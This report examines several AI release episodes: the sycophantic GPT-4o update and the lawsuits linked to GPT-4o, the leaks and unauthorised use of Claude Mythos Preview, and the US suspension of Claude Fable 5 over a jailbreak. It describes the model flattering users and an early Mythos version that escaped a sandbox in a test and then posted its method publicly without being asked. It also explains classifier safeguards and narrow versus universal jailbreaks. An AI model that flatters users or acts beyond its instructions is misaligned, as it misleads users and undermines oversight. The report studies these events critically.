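Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times investigation, reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, and that management then approved the launch to prioritise engagement. If so, OpenAI's managers overrode a specific warning about the fault that users soon noticed, which is worse than overriding a vague unease. OpenAI had an obvious interest in giving the milder account, although employees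 may remember their warnings as clearer than they were.

The launch seems premature on OpenAI's own account, although there is a reasonable defence of it. A company that cancelled a launch whenever a tester disliked the model's tone would rarely launch anything, and OpenAI knew that it could reverse this update. But the testers were the only people checking for this sort of problem, and good results in maths or coding did not address their concern. OpenAI could have held the update back while it built a test for what they had noticed.

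### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. This took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

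OpenAI could withdraw the update because it hosted the model and still had the old version. If it had published the updated model's weights, users who enjoyed the flattery could have kept using that version.

The rollback could not undo anything people had done on the model's advice during those few days. The restored version, from March, was less flattering but not necessarily safe, since The Decoder reported that it also had problems with sycophancy.

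Microsoft had a similar problem in February 2023, when it gave a first group of users access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. In long conversations the chatbot insulted and threatened some of them, and it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the model. Ten days after the launch, the company limited each conversation to five questions. It could make this change overnight because it hosted the service.

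### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI had previously used its tests for problems such as deception and hallucination, the invention of false information, mostly to track progress. It now promised to treat these problems, along with unreliability and bad personality traits, as reasons to block a launch. It would do so even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to:

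- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its launch and comment on it;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI made the last promise because it had also communicated the April update poorly. It had expected the update to be subtle, so it had not announced the change proactively, and it had included too little about the changes in its release notes. In its first account, the company had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them choose among several personalities.

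The first promise matters most because it addresses the decision to ship. Better tests would have caught this fault, but there will always be others that nobody has written a test for. Outsiders cannot easily check whether testers now have the power OpenAI promised them, although the company did cancel a release in September 2026.

The April update did not threaten a catastrophe such as a mass-casualty attack. OpenAI had separate tests for whether potentially frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and its failure to measure sycophancy is not evidence that those tests were poor. The decision to ship the update is more relevant to catastrophic risk, because managers trusted good scores on tests that did not cover the problem over the judgement of people who had used the model. With a more dangerous model, the same mistake could do irreversible harm in the days before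 a rollback.

Outsiders can also study this decision in unusual detail, because within about a week of the launch OpenAI had published the dates, the test results and the testers' doubts, and had admitted its error. The software developer Willison (2025) found the company's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. But OpenAI wrote both accounts, and the dispute over the testers' warning suggests that even the longer second one may be incomplete.

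### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Four of the seven had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs' central allegation is that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

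These lawsuits concern GPT-4o as a whole, not only the update OpenAI withdrew. OpenAI kept the model in ChatGPT until February 2026, and some of the deaths in related cases happened months after the rollback. Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died in July 2025. Her mother alleges that Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times over 18 months and that OpenAI's safety systems never intervened. In another case, the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, allege that he died of an accidental overdose after following GPT-4o's advice about combining drugs.

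Several plaintiffs trace the harm to the model's original launch on 13 May 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, they allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. They claim that its chief executive, Sam Altman, ordered this after learning that Google would present its Gemini model on 14 May.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for severe risks, supported part of this claim when speaking anonymously to reporters in 2024. The person confirmed that the evaluations had taken place in a single week and called the timing "squeezed", but considered the week sufficient to complete the tests, according to the Sun Journal. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey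 Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff, Futurism reported in *We basically failed at the process*.

There is therefore good evidence that the testing period was short, but Altman's order and motive remain allegations. It is also unclear whether more time would have helped the people in these cases. The preparedness team looked for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and a longer round of the same tests might have revealed nothing about how the model treated lonely or suicidal users.

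OpenAI disputes responsibility for the deaths. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denied this and argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In Nelson's case, a spokesperson said that the version he used was no longer available and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*.

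The courts have so far ruled only on procedure, not on whether GPT-4o was defective or caused any of these deaths. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) granted a request to coordinate 12 of the California cases and paused them until a judge was assigned to manage them together. By August the judge in charge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs.

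A separate federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. In April 2026 the judge allowed the case to continue alongside a similar one in state court, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026).

Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI rushed from one model to the next with too little testing, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged. In early December, the families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths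 Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026).

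## Claude Mythos Preview: restricted access and an intrusion

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at attacking computer systems for general release, and offered it only to selected organisations. A small group of outsiders reportedly started using it without permission the same day. In a separate mistake in March, Anthropic had exposed draft announcements of the model, but not the model itself.

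### The March leak

Anthropic kept the text, images and documents for its website in an outside supplier's publishing software. The software made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it as private, and staff apparently forgot to do this for some files. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that people with some technical knowledge could retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files. Anthropic blocked public access to the files the same day, after Nolan's magazine, Fortune, alerted it. The company blamed human error.

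Many of the files were old banners and logos, but some were drafts of a blog post about an unreleased model, named Mythos in one version and Capybara in another. In the drafts, Anthropic called the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*). It planned to give a small group of organisations access first so that they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that the model was also very expensive to run, and that Anthropic wanted to make it more efficient before any general release.

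A few days later Anthropic accidentally included about 500,000 lines of internal source code in a release of its programming tool, Claude Code, according to Fortune (2026). It again blamed human error and said it had not exposed any sensitive customer data or credentials.

Neither mistake let anyone use Mythos Preview. People who read the drafts learned that the model existed and roughly what it could do. Access to the model would have let them use it to look for flaws in a bank's software until Anthropic noticed and cut them off, and having the weights would have let them continue indefinitely, without filters or monitoring.

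The March leak therefore seems to have done little harm beyond embarrassing Anthropic and giving rivals and hackers early notice. It is also weak evidence that the weights were at risk. Anthropic protects the systems that handle them with significant additional security, according to its *System Card* (2026), the report on abilities and safety published with the model.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

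Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Its main reason was the model's skill with software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities over a few weeks that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance.

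Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

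Anthropic compared its models by giving them crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asking them to develop exploits. In earlier work, its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably and could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use one. But the test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so these exploits would not necessarily have worked against real users.

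The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, and that nobody could yet say how it would do against well-defended ones.

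Anthropic chose to withhold the model, although its own rules did not require it to. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, Anthropic assessed whether Mythos Preview could help people make chemical or biological weapons, act against its developer's wishes, or greatly speed up research. It judged that the catastrophic risks remained low. OpenAI, by contrast, had a formal threshold for hacking, and in February it released GPT-5.3-Codex after deciding that the model met that threshold. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking its published rules, which suggests that following such rules is not enough to show that a release is responsible.

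Using the model inside the company still carried risks, even though the public had no access to it. Anthropic began internal deployment on 24 February, after its first 24-hour review of whether a model might damage internal systems. In a later test, Anthropic instructed an early version to escape from a sandbox and message a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. It did not reach its own weights or any internal systems. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky these early versions were when it first deployed them.

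### How large the jump was

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Altman runs a competitor, but Anthropic also stood to gain from a reputation for building the most powerful model, and the cost of running Mythos gave the company a commercial reason to limit access.

The most useful outside check is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026), which reviewed the public evidence. It treated finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them as separate skills, because a successful attack requires both and a model may improve at only one.

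Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploitation than earlier models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, though the 90% confidence interval was wide, at 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. Some earlier comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

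The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations had also started searching much harder, helped by Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use, so the increase could have come from more searching rather than from the new model being better at it.

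Older models were already good at this work. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked code library for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found only one new vulnerability, of low severity. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious, both of which save defenders a lot of time.

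These findings support the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, because attackers need exploits and the model had clearly improved at producing them. They give less support to the claim that defenders needed this particular model, because defenders might have found many of the same flaws with already public models for the same money.

### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic called its restricted programme Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

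In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, according to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The programme relied on several controls, each with a different purpose.

| Control | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
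|---|---|---|
| Vetting organisations | Giving the model to likely attackers | Careless or dishonest people at approved organisations and their contractors |
| Terms limiting use to cybersecurity | Partners using the model for other purposes | Use by people who never agreed to the terms |
| Security requirements for new partners | Poor protection of accounts and systems | Mistakes by partners that meet the requirements |
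| Monitoring for hacking misuse | Attacks going unnoticed | Harm before anyone responds, and misuse that looks ordinary |
| Filters for biological and some chemical weapons requests | Help with making such weapons | Hacking requests |
| Security of the weights | Theft of a complete copy | Use of the model through a partner |

Anthropic monitored hacking requests to Mythos Preview but did not block them, because defenders often need to make the same requests as attackers. For example, a security team may want a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic planned to block many such requests in models for the general public, but for Mythos Preview it relied on choosing trustworthy partners. If an intruder reached the model with a partner's settings, no filter would have stopped a request for an exploit, although the model might have refused.

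### The unauthorised users

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic confirmed very little of the report, and most of the details come from unnamed sources.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
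| Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's environment | Anthropic's statement |
| There was no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment | Anthropic's statement |
| The group had used the model since 7 April | An unnamed source, with documents, screenshots and a live demonstration |
| Someone employed by a contractor was involved | Bloomberg's reporting |
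| The group did not use the model for hacking | An unnamed source |
| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | A member of the group |

The screenshots and the demonstration, noted by SiliconANGLE (2026), make it fairly credible that the group was able to use the model. They are much weaker evidence of what the group did with it when no reporter was watching. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reported that members were "building simple websites". The group said it was motivated by curiosity, but The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* pointed out that good intentions are not a reliable safeguard.

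News outlets also described Anthropic's denial differently. The Next Web reported that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Landymore wrote in *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI* that the company had found no evidence of unauthorised access at all, which is a much stronger claim. The Next Web's version fits better with the statement Anthropic gave to Bloomberg. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

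If Bloomberg's source was right, the group used the model for two weeks before the public learned of the access. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", so it may have learned of the problem from journalists, although it did not say so. Its monitoring probably would not have helped much, because the monitors looked for signs of hacking and making simple websites would have shown few.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if "some random Discord online forum" could get in, China already had. A government would probably try harder than a group of hobbyists, but Lindner offered no evidence that one had succeeded, and a government that did would have good reason to keep quiet.

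The intrusion was a limited accidental release. The reports described people using the model, not taking its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article nevertheless said that the users had "leaked" the model. On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. According to Landymore, no serious harm seems to have followed.

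### Why every partner adds a point of failure

An organisation that uses a model has to give some of its people access, and outsiders could get in through those people's passwords, laptops or colleagues. Some of the people with access work for contractors that the developer did not choose. Lindner estimated that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview across the partner companies, and said that a lapse "was bound to happen".

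As with the researchers who received Meta's LLaMA, small individual risks add up. If 40 organisations have access and each independently has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during the programme, the chance of at least one lapse is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%.

The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has published a measured rate. The result still helps show what happens as a programme grows.

| Places where a lapse could happen | Chance of at least one lapse |
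|---|---|
| 40 organisations | 33% |
| 40 organisations with three contractors each (160 places) | 80% |
| 200 organisations | 87% |

Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion. To keep the overall risk at 33%, each member's chance of failure would have to be about 0.2%, one-fifth of the original figure. This is a good argument for the security requirements Anthropic set for new members, but security would have to improve greatly just to offset the programme's growth.

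In practice, partners' lapses are not fully independent, because many partners may use the same contractor or cloud service. This makes it less likely that at least one partner fails, but a single failure can expose several partners at once. A developer also can't reduce the risk much by checking only its direct partners if their contractors have access too.

Unlike Meta after the LLaMA leak, Anthropic could end an intrusion once it knew about it. It therefore had more reason to accept a fairly high chance of a lapse, provided it could notice one quickly. By that standard, the reported two weeks of undetected use are more worrying than the intrusion itself.

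### The head start and who receives it

Partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. Mozilla used the model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which benefits everyone who installs the repaired version. For most of the organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

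A head start helps only if partners fix the flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become slower than finding them. It also expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and some might release theirs without safeguards. On 2 June the company wrote that it had not developed safeguards strong enough for general release and that, as far as it knew, no one else had either. A week later, however, it launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class.

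The main complaint about the programme is that a private company decided who would be protected first. Tech Brew pointed out that Anthropic had not published a full list of partners. It also cited an Axios report that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect the country's critical systems, had no access, even though the National Security Agency was already using the model. Landymore wrote that the European Union had no access either, despite at least three meetings with Anthropic.

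*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the AI policy institute IAPS, described the programme as limiting Mythos to a few major technology companies and urged governments to treat such models as a national security risk. Large companies were a sensible place to start because so many people depend on their software. But they also have the biggest security teams, and Lindner worried that smaller companies would struggle most against attackers with AI. A hospital that runs outdated software gains little when Microsoft fixes a flaw in a newer version.

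This complaint is a reason to change who decides on access, but not a good reason to give the model to everyone. A general release would have given attackers the model's strongest skill at the same time as defenders. Anthropic partly accepted the complaint and suggested that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually take over this kind of work. Until such a body exists, a company that delays access to make it fairer also delays repairs.

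In September 2026 Toh and Jain proposed putting such decisions on a more regular footing. Their system has three tiers:

- **AI for Learning** covers models with deliberately limited abilities, which anyone could use anonymously and often download.
- **AI for Exploration** covers stronger models for research and business, with registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises.
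- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the most capable systems, which only vetted organisations could use, with records of what they do.

A model's tier would depend on its capability, how independently it acts, the possible consequences in its field, and its purpose and safety record. If these factors pointed to different tiers, the highest would apply, so a company could not put a model with Mythos Preview's hacking skills in the learning tier by selling it to schools. Toh and Jain want independent evaluators, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify these decisions instead of leaving them to developers.

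OpenAI introduced its own restricted hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview. In October, Anthropic divided its access programme for security professionals into three levels. Applicants now ask for the level that suits their work, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. An independent evaluator could make these decisions more accountable, for instance by publishing its criteria and hearing appeals, though it might work more slowly than a company.

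Neither arrangement would prevent a contractor's mistake, but tiers could reduce the damage if most organisations received only the abilities they needed. For example, a hospital could have a model that finds and repairs flaws in the hospital's software but refuses to write exploits. An intruder who got in through the hospital would then gain much less than one who reached the full model.

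## Claude Fable 5: a release suspended by the US government

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The model had the same kind of hacking skill that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Officials accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, while Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with stricter filters.

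### Three days in June

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order inviting developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected organisations |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury secretary that Amazon researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
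| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down worldwide |
| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 within days of its launch. They found a way past its safeguards and told Anthropic. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) used interviews with more than half a dozen people to reconstruct what followed. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He told Bessent the same day, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities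 of every frontier model, including those from other companies.

On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to comply and had received no earlier warning. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*). The order, signed by the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by 10 pm.

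Amazon's report probably triggered the suspension but was not the only cause. Officials had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. They had also lost some trust in how Anthropic chose its partners. The government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and the company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the firm off when asked, but the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched, Herrera and Nolan wrote, citing the Washington Post.

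### Why Fable 5's safety depended on its filters

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its hacking safeguards lifted, to the cyber defenders in Project Glasswing. Everyone else got Fable 5, with the safeguards in place.

The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers while someone is using the model. If a classifier flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the request went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5, and the user received a notice. The same happened when a classifier flagged possible distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competitor. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch.

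Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. It called this buffer a safety margin and made it much larger than in any earlier launch. It also trained the model to decline dangerous requests, and it kept all traffic for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse. The retention rule overrode agreements not to store some business customers' data, according to The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

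This design made a strong model available for ordinary work without offering its hacking skills to everyone, but the model still had those skills. When a filter fails on a weak model, the user gains little dangerous ability. If all of Fable 5's filters had failed, anyone with an account would have had something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, argued in the government's favour that if people could easily get past the safeguards, the danger to national security was foreseeable.

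Evidence about the filters therefore mattered more than evidence about the model. In Anthropic's hacking tests, Fable 5 made no progress with its classifiers on, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests, though the partner tested only single-message requests. A public contest with rewards for finding flaws ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. However, the British government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

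### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak gets a model to do one specific thing that its safeguards should block, while a universal jailbreak opens up a whole class of harmful behaviour. The difference matters because a serious attack on a computer network has many stages, such as studying the target, finding a flaw, exploiting it and moving between machines. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak may get help with one stage and then face the filters again at the next, while an attacker with a universal jailbreak could get help with all of them.

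Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added a milder category, the minor jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets past a classifier but stays within the safety margin, so it yields only answers that are probably harmless. Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then, including Amazon's, in this category.

The company also proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The last column below applies these criteria to the Amazon finding, based on what Anthropic and outside experts have disclosed.

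| Criterion | Question | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take the user beyond existing tools? | Apparently not far, since weaker models found the same flaws |
| Breadth | For how many different hacking tasks does it work? | Apparently few |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much skill and effort would it take to turn it into an attack? | Unclear |
| Discoverability | How easily can someone obtain the technique? | Specialists found it within about two days of the launch |

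A scale like this would have given both sides something definite to argue about in June, but it scores only the jailbreaks people have found. Someone may later extend a narrow jailbreak or combine it with others. Anthropic thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

### The government's grounds

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI chief, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case in a post on X the day after the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as claiming that the jailbreak enabled the "operability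 of a cyber weapon".

Lutnick's letters were less specific. On 12 June he told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. On 26 June he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong people, and had found the safeguards appropriate for a list of approved organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list at any time. 9to5Mac reported that his 30 June letter ended the licence requirement because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

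Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, testified to a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that the bureau had not consulted other departments as it does for licences, and was not required to. Semafor had earlier reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the jailbreak, but it could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter with the company.

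The best argument for the order is that Anthropic itself had said models of this class were dangerous without strong safeguards, and an investor with no obvious wish to harm the company then reported that the safeguards had failed. An official who heard this could reasonably have wanted the model offline until someone had checked. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quoted the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually. Yann LeCun likewise blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering".

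But a company's warnings about a model do not show that a particular bypass is dangerous, and the government has published nothing that does. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the hacking abilities that the Fable 5 jailbreak supposedly exposed. The jailbreak was therefore no reason to take Mythos 5 from them. Worries about the partner list might have been a reason, but Sacks did not mention them.

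Anthropic's critics in the administration also had other motives to act, since the company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "simply cartoonish". The AI policy publication Transformer accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight but objected that the government had made this decision without formal testing or an agreed threshold.

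### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic first argued that the bypass was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, the company described the bypass as revealing a few minor, already known software flaws. On 30 June it acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, has read Amazon's findings and broadly agreed with Anthropic. She said the findings involved prompts meant for defensive work and did not show mass exploitation, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). She appears to be the outside expert whom Anthropic had asked to assess the findings, so she was not wholly independent, though she also sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Alex Stamos, a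 former Facebook security chief who had talked to technical staff involved in the dispute, said the abilities Amazon had flagged did not seem unique to Anthropic's models.

Anthropic also argued that withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little, because other models gave the same help. In tests after the shutdown, it found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one exploit demonstration.

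This is the marginal-risk argument. It is strong against a recall based on Amazon's examples alone, because anyone who wanted those results could have got them elsewhere on 13 June. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could check. The argument is weaker as a defence of the launch. Weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers happened to extract, but a more persistent attacker might have built on the same weakness to extract more from Fable 5.

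Anthropic also warned that a standard under which every narrow jailbreak justified a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is correct, because jailbreaks are so common that hardly any model could meet that standard. But the government may not have held it. An official told Axios that other models on the market had not reached Mythos's level and that future models above that level would have to go through the government first. Such a rule would not have affected most models in June.

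It would also have been hard to apply. Krikorian pointed out in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at the AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, and Mythos Preview in 3. A difference of one success in ten attempts is too small to show which model is more dangerous. And if officials wanted filters that nobody could bypass, as some press accounts suggested, no developer could have met the demand. The government seems to have accepted this, since it let Fable 5 return with filters that Anthropic openly described as imperfect.

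### Was the launch premature?

The Amazon report is weak evidence that Anthropic launched too early. Anthropic had predicted narrow jailbreaks, had built several layers of protection against them, and could switch the model off within hours. It said it had received no reports of a jailbreak leading to actual harm.

A better argument that the launch was premature comes from Anthropic's own publications. A week before the launch, the company still considered its safeguards too weak for general release. Anthropic had worked on the filters for months and had doubled the staff assigned to them in the final month, so the safeguards may have become strong enough in that last week. But one of the most capable outside testers had just made quick progress towards a universal jailbreak, the one kind of failure that would have exposed the model's full abilities. Letting the institute finish its testing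 would have delayed the launch by a few weeks.

Anthropic said its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". This was sensible for a hosted model, because overly broad filters only inconvenience users and the developer can loosen them after launch. The wish to release soon is a less convincing reason for cutting short the search for universal jailbreaks. The launch was therefore probably somewhat early, although the government did not give this reason in public. The evidence hardly justified an overnight worldwide recall.

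### Export control as a recall tool

The United States had no law designed for withdrawing an AI model, so the Commerce Department used its power over exports. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The department can send such a letter without public consultation, and the letter takes effect at once. The department had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

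Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Lutnick applied this idea to the use of a model, so the order covered a French engineer in Paris, a French engineer in California, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting everyone out, including the American citizens whom the order allowed to continue.

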